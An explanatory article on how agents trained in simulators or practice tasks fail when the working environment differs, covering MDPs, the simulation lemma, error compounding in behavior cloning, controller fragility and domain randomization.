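# When an agent's working environment differs from its training environment: robustness by training and robustness by design

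## Agents, environments and the ways they can differ

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Everything outside the agent is its environment. A thermostat is an agent, and so are a warehouse robot, a chess program and a language model that books flights through a travel company's software. Designers usually train or tune an agent using a model of its working environment, a simulator or a set of practice tasks. The training environment never matches the working environment exactly, and an agent that excels in training sometimes fails at work. Robustness is the ability to keep performing despite the difference.

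Some researchers try to make an agent robust by training it in varied or hostile conditions, others by building caution into the rule it uses to choose actions, and others by letting it adapt while in use. Comparing these approaches requires a common vocabulary, most of which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

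### One robot, in words and in symbols

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning introduces the vocabulary with a robot that roams an office looking for empty soda cans and runs on a rechargeable battery. The robot's state, meaning the facts about the present that matter for what happens next, is its battery level, which is either high or low. The actions it can take at each step are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, going back to base to recharge.

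The dynamics are how the state changes in response to an action. If the robot searches with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and otherwise drops to low. If it searches with a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β and otherwise runs out, and someone has to rescue and recharge the robot. Each can earns a reward of 1, and each rescue gives a reward of −3. The textbook doesn't specify the other numbers, so we assume that α and β are both 0.9, a completed search brings in two cans on average, and waiting brings in one.

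| Battery | Action | What happens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | stays high (0.9) or drops to low (0.1) | 2 |
| high | wait | stays high | 1 |
| low | search | stays low (0.9) or runs flat, with a rescue and a recharge to high (0.1) | 1.5 |
| low | wait | stays low | 1 |
| low | recharge | returns to high | 0 |

A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The return is the total reward over the task, and the horizon is the number of steps the task lasts. The horizon can change which policy is best. With a low battery and one step left, the robot should search, because searching is worth 1.5 and the other actions are worth 1 and 0. With six or more steps left, it should recharge, because giving up one step lets it then search for several steps with no risk of needing a rescue.

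A Markov decision process, or MDP, expresses the same things in symbols. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, dynamics P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R and a horizon T. The dynamics give the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually multiply each successive reward by another factor of γ, slightly below 1, to keep the total finite.

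J(π, M) denotes the average return of policy π in environment M. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximizes J(π, M) for a single M, the nominal model, which is assumed to be correct during design or training. Under mismatch, the agent then works in a different environment, M′. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between M and M′. The performance gap is the difference between J(π, M) and J(π, M′), so it also depends on the policy. A designer can therefore succeed with an imperfect simulator if the policy does well in both environments. But a small performance gap doesn't guarantee a good policy. A can-collecting robot that always waits has no performance gap, however its battery behaves, yet it collects little more than half the cans it could.

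### Five kinds of mismatch

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide one step of interaction into the starting state, the observation, the execution of the policy, the dynamics and the reward. They define a shift as a change in the process that generates at least one of these parts. For comparing remedies, it helps to use five slightly different kinds of shift, which cover the software interfaces of language-model agents and goals that training leaves ambiguous.

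**What the agent senses.** An agent usually receives an observation of the state rather than the state itself, and the same state can produce different observations in training and at work. Many simulators add sensor noise of constant strength, whereas real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects and give noisier readings with distance. The agent may be unable to detect such a mismatch at first. Wibowo and colleagues imagine a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts there only 30% of the time, and someone has mirrored its camera. It sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it can detect the change only when it moves.

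**How the world responds.** The same action in the same state can have different consequences in training and in use. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of battery voltage, which drops under load, so real motors deliver less torque than simulated ones. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors as part of its environment because the agent cannot change them at will. If an ageing battery lowers the can-collector's β from 0.9 to 0.75, a search on low charge at the last step earns 0.75 on average instead of 1.5. Waiting would then be better, but a policy fixed in training would keep searching. Moving obstacles are a mismatch only if the rule for their movement changes. If they always advance one cell per step, their movement is part of the dynamics the agent learned.

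Environments can differ in **how actions must be expressed**. A robot's firmware may require target positions where the simulator took target speeds. Language-model agents act by writing calls to software tools, each with a name and a list of arguments. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool definitions, for instance by merging several tools into one, without changing the tasks or the executable actions. They tested eleven models on up to 32 equivalent versions, and success rates ranged from 0% to 97%.

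Changing only the names of an agent's actions can sharply lower its score. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the available actions but kept a full description of each. AgentLM-14b, a model fine-tuned on recordings of successful runs, scored 61.2 on a simulated shopping site with the original names and about 4 and 3 with two sets of new ones. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning on these tasks, scored slightly higher after the renaming. But fine-tuning on recordings cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when meaningless symbols replaced the names.

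An agent's working environment can differ from its training environment only in how often each situation occurs, while every situation still works as it did in training. Suppose a can-collecting robot trained in an office where it nearly always began the day fully charged. It had little chance to learn what to do on a low battery. In a second office, where staff often forget to plug it in, that undertrained part of its policy determines what it does for most of the day.

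Training may not separate the intended goal from similar-looking ones. Suppose every can in the practice office stood beside a blue bin. "Collect cans" and "go to blue bins" would then earn the same reward, so nothing in training would favour one over the other. In an office with cans on the desks, the two goals call for different actions. A goal like "go to blue bins" is a proxy goal, and competently pursuing it after such a change is goal misgeneralization. Here the reward is right but the training experience is too narrow. A badly chosen reward is a different problem. Sutton and Barto warn, for example, that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them and lose the game.

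An agent's tolerance of one kind of mismatch is poor evidence that it will tolerate another, so calling it robust means little without specifying the kind of mismatch. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmarks and ran their own grid-world experiments, and found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the interaction changed. None of the studies they mapped had tested a change in the observation mechanism. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than sixty tasks that can disturb observations, actions and the environment separately or together. They found that current algorithms often fell short even when only one of these was disturbed.

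### Who settles the response, and when

A worn battery calls for a response, such as recharging sooner. The approaches differ over who settles that response, and when.

In training-time robustness, the agent learns how to handle such differences through experience, before it starts work. The designer might draw a new value of β at random for each practice run, which is a simple case of domain randomization. If the resulting policy recharges sooner, that is because recharging sooner worked better in the practice runs, not because anyone programmed it.

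In design-time robustness, the designer determines how cautious the robot is by writing a decision rule. The rule might allow β to be anything between 0.75 and 0.9 and choose the action whose worst result over that range is best, which is known as maximin. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that an ordinary MDP needs exact transition probabilities, and a robust MDP replaces them with an uncertainty set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) shows a common way to build the set, which is to start from the nominal dynamics P° and include every alternative P whose distance from P° is at most a budget ρ. The robot's caution then follows from the rule by calculation, and it covers a worn battery that the robot has never experienced, provided the real battery lies inside the set.

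The line between robustness by training and robustness by design is not perfectly sharp, because training also requires someone to choose the range of practice batteries. But choosing what an agent will experience is different from choosing the criterion it must act on, and the two choices can go wrong in different ways.

The choice between training and design is separate from the choice between doing well on average and guarding against the worst case. Suppose half the robots have new batteries (β = 0.9) and half have worn ones (β = 0.75), and a robot with low charge and one step left does not know which it has. Searching earns 1.5 with a new battery and 0.75 with a worn one, or 1.125 on average. Waiting earns 1, so it is worse than searching on average but better in the worst case. The average-case aim is to maximize the expected value of J(π, M) over a distribution of environments. *Robot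 Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives this objective for domain randomization. The worst-case aim is to maximize the smallest J(π, M) over an uncertainty set.

Either aim, average or worst-case performance, can be pursued by design or by training. A designer can write an average over possible batteries into a planning rule. Training can target the worst case by having an opponent pick the most damaging battery, within limits, each time the robot practises. Gu, Shi and their co-authors describe this adversarial training as a two-player game in which the agent's loss is the opponent's gain, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) surveys methods that attack the agent's observations or its dynamics in this way. These methods combine design and training, because the designer sets the worst-case aim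 and the limits, and the agent learns how to respond. How much robustness the agent gains depends on the opponent, since a weak one does not find the worst cases.

### From feedback control to language-model agents

Feedback devices that tolerate imprecise knowledge are ancient, but robust control took shape as a field from the late 1970s. In the two decades before, theorists had learned to compute the best possible controller for a given mathematical model, often without allowing for errors in the model. One such controller, the LQG regulator, is optimal for a linear system with random noise and acts on an estimate of the state computed from noisy measurements. Earlier work had proved that a simpler regulator, with direct access to the state, stays stable despite errors of up to 60 degrees in the timing of the feedback signal (its phase) and 6 decibels in its strength. *Guaranteed margins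 for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) used a counterexample with only two state variables to show that the full regulator has no such guaranteed margins. The paper's abstract reads, in full, "There are none." During the 1980s theorists developed methods that start from an explicit bound on the model's error and guarantee performance for every system within that bound, which is a clear example of design-time robustness.

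Reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem later. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the term "robust reinforcement learning" to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who built disturbances and modelling errors into the learning problem, an early hybrid of robustness by training and robustness by design. Roboticists had meanwhile met the same problem in practice. Muratore and colleagues recount that Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of robots overfitting to effects that exist only in simulation. In 1995 Nick Jakobi and his colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors during learning, and arguably achieved the first transfer of a learned controller from a simulator to a real robot.

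Simulators can now run thousands of robots at once, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit such training with drone-racing policies that beat human champions. Success depends heavily on the task. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee contrasts walking with hammering. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and reported that the policy worked on the real machine without changes. Floors are easy to simulate because they don't move, whatever the robot does. A hammer shifts in the grip, and if the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

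The same vocabulary now covers software. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), an environment may be a web page or an external tool, and an action may be a motor torque, a call to a program or a piece of generated text. Developers train language-model agents in artificial task environments much as roboticists train robots in simulators. Lee attributes the rapid progress of coding agents to a very small gap between their training and working environments, because a programming language follows exact rules in both. He expects slower progress in most office jobs, which involve other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee argues by analogy and does not measure the gap, and exact rules do not close it on their own. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the software carried out the same actions under the same rules throughout, but some models went from success to complete failure when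 only the form of the tool definitions changed.

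## Why a small difference can cause a large failure

If an agent's simulator is wrong by one percent, the agent may perform just as well in its working environment or fail completely, depending on what happens to errors after they arise. Errors can add up over a long task, and feedback between the agent and its environment can multiply them. Tuning an agent closely to its nominal model can remove its margin for error. An agent can also come to rely on something that never varied in training, and then a single small change to it is enough to make the agent fail.

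### Errors that add up over a long task

Suppose the can-collecting robot trains in a simulator without stairs and then works in an office with a stairwell. It earns a reward of 1 at every step in both places, but in the office it has a 0.5% chance per step of falling down the stairs, after which it earns nothing more. The two environments are almost identical at any single step, but the expected loss of reward grows with the number of steps the robot works.

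| Horizon (steps) | Average return lost | Share of maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 2% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 801 | 80% |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 95, which is close to ten squared. The robot has ten times as many chances to fall in the longer task, and it typically loses ten times as much reward when it does. The loss grows more slowly after that because the robot can fall only once.

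The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, turns this reasoning into a general bound. It measures the transition error, ε_T, by adding up the differences between the two environments' probabilities for each possible next state, and taking the largest such total. In the office, falling is more likely than in the simulator by 0.005 and staying upright is less likely by 0.005, so ε_T is 0.01. The reward error, ε_R, is the largest difference in average reward at any one step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the returns of the same policy in the two environments differ by at most

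ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count towards a discounted total, and also the largest possible return. The formula multiplies the transition error by the square of the effective horizon because an error at any step can affect all later rewards. It multiplies the reward error by the horizon only once because a wrong reward affects only that step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this squared growth as the reason some researchers who train agents inside learned models keep the simulated runs to fewer than about ten steps.

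With γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 out of a maximum return of 100. It is tempting to conclude that a 1% error can cost half the return, but no pair of environments does that much damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual proof counts some of the same probability as lost more than once. They tracked how much the two environments' distributions over states still overlap, which shrinks by a factor of at worst 1 − ε_T/2 per step. With no reward error, the largest possible loss is then

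1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which comes to about 33. The stairwell reaches this limit exactly. Losing half the return takes an ε_T of about 0.02, which means misplacing a full 1% of the probability at every step. The squared formula is accurate when the error is very small and increasingly pessimistic as it grows. Still, a third of the return is a lot to lose to a half-percent chance.

### When an imitator leaves its teacher's path

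Errors can also accumulate when the working environment matches the training environment but the policy is slightly wrong. In behavior cloning, a developer records an expert at work and trains an agent to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into, so a mistake may put the agent in a situation it never trained on, where it is more likely to err again. The agent's own mistakes therefore change how often it meets each situation, which creates a mismatch with training even though the environment is the same.

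*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), the classic analysis, shows that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For example, an imitator might err 10% of the time on the first of 100 steps and never on the others, as long as it stays on the expert's path. Its average error rate on recordings of the expert is 0.1%, which would suggest 0.1 mistakes per run. But if it never recovers from a bad first step, it errs on all 100 steps in 10% of runs, an average of ten mistakes per run.

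This growth depends on circumstances even when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes later work in which the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon, provided the expert is deterministic, the training objective is suitable and the imitator can represent the expert's policy. The last condition may matter most. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports strong dependence on the horizon when an agent with partial information imitates an expert. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little dependence, but their imitators could match their experts. The paper tentatively concludes that an imitator's inability to represent the expert does more harm than a shortage of recordings.

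Continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor forces, make the problem much worse because an imitator will almost never reproduce them exactly, whereas it can pick exactly the right item from a list. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert is in control. They assumed that the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state and involve no randomness.

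The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a similarly simple policy. A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no noise or the same kind of noise everywhere. For every such method, there is a task with a horizon of H steps on which the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor rises to 2^H and applies to every kind of policy, as long as the state has enough dimensions.

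The proof relies on two systems that the recordings cannot distinguish. Each has a state with two parts, p and q, and with one choice of the proof's constants p changes as follows, where u is the action that affects it:

- System A: p′ = 1.5p + 0.75q + u
- System B: p′ = −0.875p + 0.75q + u

In the recordings of this part of the task, p is always zero, and the expert keeps it there by choosing u = −0.75q. A faithful imitator has to do the same. If a small error elsewhere makes p slightly different from zero, a simple policy responds with roughly u = −0.75q + ap, for some number a. In system A, the deviation is multiplied by 1.5 + a at each step, so it shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5. In system B, the multiplier is −0.875 + a, so a has to be between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a works for both systems, and the imitator can't tell from the recordings which system it is in, because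 p never moves in them. The best compromise value of a multiplies the deviation by about 1.19 per step in either system, or 31-fold in 20 steps.

Both systems settle down if left alone. In system A this happens because p also affects q, and q then pushes p back. Copying the expert's response to q cancels that push, so imitation removes what made the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues saw this when they trained imitators on a simulated task of this kind. As training continued, the error on held-out recordings fell while the deviation in use rose. Random actions ended up doing better than every learned policy, because the system recovered from them by itself.

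### Three ways to stop the growth

The exponential result has conditions, and breaking any of several of them prevents the exponential growth in error. One way is to change the data. If the expert's runs are spread out enough to include small deviations in every direction, the imitator can learn the corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, for a given error on the recordings, the error of ordinary behavior cloning then grows only in proportion to the horizon. Experts who perform well rarely produce such deviations on their own. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analysed creating them by disturbing some of the expert's actions as they are carried out, while recording the actions the expert intended. This works even for systems that are unstable when left alone, provided the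 expert can stabilize them and the dynamics are smooth.

Another way is action chunking, in which the agent observes once, chooses several actions and carries them all out before observing again. If the system is stable when left alone, errors have time to fade during each chunk before the imperfect policy reacts to them. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task. They also warn that chunking does not always work, because in an unstable system an error keeps growing between observations.

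Richer policies can help too. Suppose a deviation x follows either x′ = 2x + u or x′ = −2x + u, and the agent doesn't know which. Any fixed rule of the form u = kx makes the deviation grow in at least one case. An agent that alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x brings it to zero within two steps in both cases, though the deviation may first grow fourfold. An agent that remembers its previous step can do better still by working out which case it is in. Diffusion policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so they can represent several different responses to the same state. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, they did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and chunking improved them further.

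Chunking clearly helps robots in practice, but it is less clear that stability is the reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares policies on simulated manipulation tasks. On one set of ten tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from the latest observation succeeded 19.8% of the time, while a chunked policy succeeded 88.7% of the time. A third policy, which also chose a new action at every step but based it on an older observation, reached 86.8%. Lazzati and colleagues argue that older observations help because they date from before much error has accumulated, and because human demonstrators pause in ways that the current state alone doesn't explain. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the chunked policy succeeded 75.2% of the time and the policy using older observations only 51.6%.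 They attribute the remaining advantage to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier moments.

### Feedback that multiplies errors

An agent that constantly corrects its course can also make a deviation grow, if its corrections are the wrong size. A system with one number for its state is enough to show this. Let x be the distance from a target, and suppose that

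x′ = 10x + bu,

where u is the controller's action and b is the strength of the motor. Left alone, the distance grows tenfold at every step. A designer who believes that b = 1 chooses u = −10x, which cancels the growth exactly and returns the system to its target in one step. If the motor has a different strength, the distance is multiplied by 10(1 − b) at each step.

| Motor strength b | Multiplier per step | A 1 mm deviation after 20 steps |
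|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | about a millionth of a millimetre |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 mm |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 38 mm |

A motor that is 5% too weak causes no noticeable harm. At 10% the system stops recovering, and at 12% its error keeps growing. The controller performs almost perfectly until the mismatch is close to the limit, so its performance gives little warning of failure. In the stairwell, by contrast, a little more error always caused a little more loss.

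The faster a system magnifies errors on its own, the smaller the difference its controller can tolerate. If the distance grew by a factor of 1.2 per step instead of 10, and the designer again chose the action that exactly cancels it, the controller would tolerate a motor up to 83% too weak. In general, if deviations grow by a factor a greater than 1 per step, this kind of control tolerates a shortfall of up to 1/a.

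### How optimization uses up the margin

For b = 1, the controller u = −10x reaches the target as fast as possible, but it is not the best at tolerating a weak motor. With u = −10.5x and a motor of the expected strength, the system overshoots, ending each step on the other side of the target at half its previous distance. But it stays stable until the motor is more than 14% too weak. With the 12% shortfall that made the first controller fail, the distance shrinks by about a quarter at each step.

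An optimizer that works only with b = 1 would never choose the second controller, because its objective measures only speed at b = 1. It would give up any amount of tolerance for the slightest gain in speed. The extra tolerance also has a drawback, since the second controller becomes unstable if the motor is about 5% too strong, while the first tolerates 10%. A designer would have to decide which kind of error is more likely, and the nominal model contains no information about that.

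Doyle's 1978 counterexample for the LQG regulator shows how far this can go. Doyle let the real strength of the actuator be m times its nominal value and asked how far m could move from 1. In his example, the system becomes unstable once m exceeds

1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight the designer puts on keeping the state close to its target, compared with saving control effort, and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. With q and σ both equal to 1, the controller can tolerate an actuator at most 5.6% stronger than expected. With both at 60 the limit is 1%, and with both at 9,600 it is 0.01%. Each controller is optimal for the problem the designer wrote down, but optimality does not guarantee an LQG controller any minimum tolerance, however small.

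The trouble comes from the regulator's estimator, which predicts the effect of each action using the nominal strength. When the real strength differs, the estimator makes errors that depend on the controller's own actions. Larger values of q and σ make the controller and the estimator respond more forcefully, so these errors lead to larger wrong actions. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often treated these adjustments as a way to make a design less sensitive. He suggested that relaxing the estimator's optimality, for instance by designing it for fictitious extra noise, might restore some of the margin.

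Optimization doesn't always have this effect. The simpler regulator with direct access to the state is also optimal for its nominal model, yet it keeps its guaranteed margins. So optimality alone doesn't make a design fragile or robust. Optimization becomes dangerous when a design can gain nominal performance by giving up tolerance, because nothing in the objective penalizes the loss. For example, a racing drone on the fastest line its simulator allows may have no thrust left to correct an error and can crash.

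An optimizer that searches through many policies in an imperfect simulator tends to pick one that performs better in the simulator than in the real environment. Lobel and Parr show that this policy's loss relative to the best policy for the real environment is at most twice the simulation lemma's bound. The factor of two arises because the simulator can both underestimate the best policy's performance and overestimate the chosen policy's.

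### Cues that never varied in training

Some failures can happen even in a short task without feedback. Suppose every desk in the practice office is 70 cm high. A robot could learn to reach to wherever it sees a can, or it could learn to reach to a height of 70 cm. Both policies succeed on every practice run, so training cannot distinguish between them, just as it could not distinguish between collecting cans and going to blue bins. In an office with 75 cm desks, the policy of reaching to 70 cm misses by 5 cm on every try, including the first.

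More practice of the same kind doesn't help, because every extra run has the same desks. Testing the robot in the practice office doesn't reveal the problem either. The imitator in the two-system proof fails for the same reason. All its recordings have p at zero, so adding more of them would still leave its response to p undetermined. In the desk example, unlike in the proof, the whole loss appears in a single step.

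Giving an agent more information can increase the number of things it might wrongly rely on. Lazzati and colleagues note that in imitation learning, policies that use the full history of observations, rather than only the present one, usually perform very poorly. Their explanation is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length while the number of demonstrations stays the same, so the agent has seen only a tiny fraction of the histories it might meet.

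The same reasoning applies to software agents that have always seen a tool under one name. In each case, the size of the change is a poor guide to the damage. A robot that ignores wallpaper, lighting and furniture may work just as well in a room where all three are different, but it will fail when the desk height changes by five centimetres if it never learned to check the height.

### When small errors stay small

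The stairwell caused such a large loss because nobody ever retrieved the robot. If someone always carried it back upstairs after ten time steps, it would spend about 5% of its time out of action, however long it worked. Without retrieval, the loss over a thousand steps is 80%. Many real mistakes can be undone, but the simulation lemma's bound must also cover those that can't.

Where the errors occur also matters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the transition error over the states and actions a policy visits in the modelled environment, instead of taking the worst error anywhere. A badly modelled stairwell on a floor the robot never visits then adds nothing to the average. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) works on how simulators are fitted, on the grounds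 that the bound is already tight and sharper analysis of the same errors would improve it little.

When feedback carries errors forward, their total effect depends on whether a deviation shrinks or grows from one step to the next. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor r and adds a new error of 1 mm. If r is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 mm, and if r is 0.9, it never exceeds 10 mm. If r is 1, the total reaches 20 mm after 20 steps and keeps rising at the same rate. If r is 1.2, it reaches about 187 mm after 20 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of the result for r below 1. When the learned policy and the real environment together form a stable system, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however many steps the task takes. But someone who doesn't know the real dynamics cannot check in advance whether the system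 is stable.

Engineers can make stability more likely. Many robot policies output a target position, and a fast low-level controller then moves the arm there. Zhang and colleagues point out that the arm and controller together form a stable system for the policy to act on, even if the arm alone is unstable. Lazzati and colleagues find that under idealized position control, in which the arm reaches whatever position the policy outputs, the worst-case error grows with the square of the horizon rather than exponentially. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the low-level controller's gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to a deviation, affect the growth of errors.

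Direct measurements suggest that small errors in simulated robots' actions usually neither correct themselves nor grow out of control. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, took states from recorded demonstrations of twelve manipulation tasks, slightly altered one action in each and replayed the rest of the recording. Over the next 24 steps, the resulting deviation neither clearly doubled nor clearly halved in 67% to 96% of states, depending on the task. It clearly grew in 3% to 31% of states and clearly shrank in at most 5.5%. Most of the growth came early, and over the first 8 steps it was clear in 40% to 85% of states. Letting the policy see the result and choose again at every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

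## The case for training agents on varied environments

A real environment differs from its simulator in more ways than anyone can list, and differences such as a weak motor, a slippery floor and a late sensor reading act together. Researchers who favour varied training conclude that, instead of relying on a designer to write a separate rule for each difference, the agent should learn its own responses by practising in many versions of the environment. None of the versions has to be exactly right, but a policy that works in all of them has a good chance of working in the real environment too.

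Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, hypothesize that "training on a maximally diverse distribution over environments leads to transfer". Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, make the same case for language-model agents. Developers usually train these agents with clear instructions and reliable tools, then expect them to adjust to worse conditions after release.

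Varied practice makes shortcuts useless. A robot that practises at desks of many heights cannot succeed by always reaching to 70 cm, so training favours looking for the can. Varied practice can also restore the margin lost by optimizing for a single model. In the earlier motor example, x′ = 10x + bu, the rule u = −10x was perfect for a motor of strength 1 but unstable at 0.88. Suppose the controller instead practises equally often with both motors, and its penalty is the square of the distance after one step. The best rule of this form is then about u = −10.6x, which multiplies the distance by −0.6 with the full-strength motor and by 0.67 with the weak one. The controller is no longer perfect with the stronger motor, but it is stable with both without anyone having written a rule for weak motors.

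### Domain randomization, step by step

Domain randomization turns this idea into a training procedure. The designer lists the properties of the simulator that might be wrong, such as masses, friction, delays, sensor noise or lighting, and gives each a range. At the start of each practice run, the computer draws a value from each range and builds a simulator with those values. The agent attempts the task there, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy according to the reward. After training, the designer puts the policy on the real robot. If the policy works there without further training, roboticists call this zero-shot transfer.

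Let ξ stand for the drawn values, p for the distribution they come from and M_ξ for the resulting simulator. Training pursues the average-case aim, so it looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, M_ξ) ].

The agent usually isn't told ξ, so it has to use a single policy for every value of ξ. Because the objective is an average over the simulators, a policy can score well while doing badly in some of them.

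Most designers draw the simulation's random values once per run. Muratore and colleagues note that this habit has no rigorous justification, but that redrawing at every step also causes problems. If the blocks in a simulated stack changed size at every step, they would lose contact or overlap, and the stack would move for no physical reason. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, object that one draw per run shows the agent too little of what might happen. Their method simulates several differently drawn instances at once, such as ten, so that the policy learns actions that allow for several outcomes. They trained a robot to catch objects this way, and the policy transferred reliably to the real world without fine-tuning.

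Training environments don't have to look realistic. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) describe an early success from 2017, when a vision system trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Muratore and colleagues add that object detectors have become more robust when trained on random colour patterns that don't appear on real objects. They know of no such benefit from simulating impossible physics, such as objects with negative mass, and doing so can make the simulator numerically unstable.

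### Choosing the ranges, and letting them grow

With domain randomization, the designer doesn't have to write a response to each variation in the environment, but someone still has to choose the range over which each property varies. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few properties that are known to matter, because the number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of properties. The noise must be large enough to be useful but small enough that the agent can still learn.

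He and Xu find that choosing randomization ranges is still largely a matter of trial and error. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains robots for dexterous manipulation, varies the stiffness and damping of the joints from half to twice their default values. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the images with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, among other changes. It reports that randomization significantly improved transfer to the real robot, but the ranges weren't tuned extensively, and the paper leaves open whether narrower or wider ones would have worked better.

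Akkaya and colleagues introduced a way to set the ranges during training, called automatic domain randomization. It works as follows:

1. Start with a single simulator that matches measurements of the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
2. Pick one property at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw all the other properties from their ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how often it succeeds. Keep a separate record for each end of each range.
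4. When a record is long enough, take its average. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.

Meanwhile, the agent keeps practising in simulators whose properties are drawn from the current ranges. The practice gets harder only as the agent improves, and it can get easier again. Testing at the ends of the ranges shows whether the policy copes with the most extreme values it has met so far. Akkaya and colleagues expected the ranges to grow far beyond what a person would set by hand. But people still choose the properties, the thresholds and the step size, and the method can't widen the range of a property that nobody listed.

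Language models have begun to take over some of this work. *DexSim2Real* (2026) notes that DeXtreme, an earlier project on turning objects in a robot hand, needed extensive manual tuning of its ranges. He and Xu describe a later system, DrEureka, in which a language model proposes both the ranges and the reward. Its proposals matched human designs, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. He and Xu consider it an open question whether anyone should delegate choices that affect safety to a language model.

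### From a robot hand to a humanoid

OpenAI (Akkaya et al., 2019) used automatic domain randomization to train a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software computed the sequence of moves, and the policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy received a reward of 5 for each completed goal and a penalty of 20 for each drop. Training ran for several months and added up to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team randomized physical properties and delays, and also added random disturbances generated by untrained neural networks to stand in for physical effects the simulator left out.

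OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that the real hand coped with situations that had never occurred in training, such as prods from a stuffed giraffe. But the hand often failed to solve the cube. The technology site Packt Hub quoted the researchers' success rates as 60% overall and 20% for the hardest scrambles.

The success came from a more accurate simulation as well as from variety. The team compared the simulated finger joints with the real ones and added tendons and pulleys to the simulation, which improved performance significantly. He and Xu report a similar lesson from a four-legged robot in 2018. Its developers had to improve their model of the motors before randomizing what they were still unsure about, because randomizing the robot's dynamics was not enough on its own.

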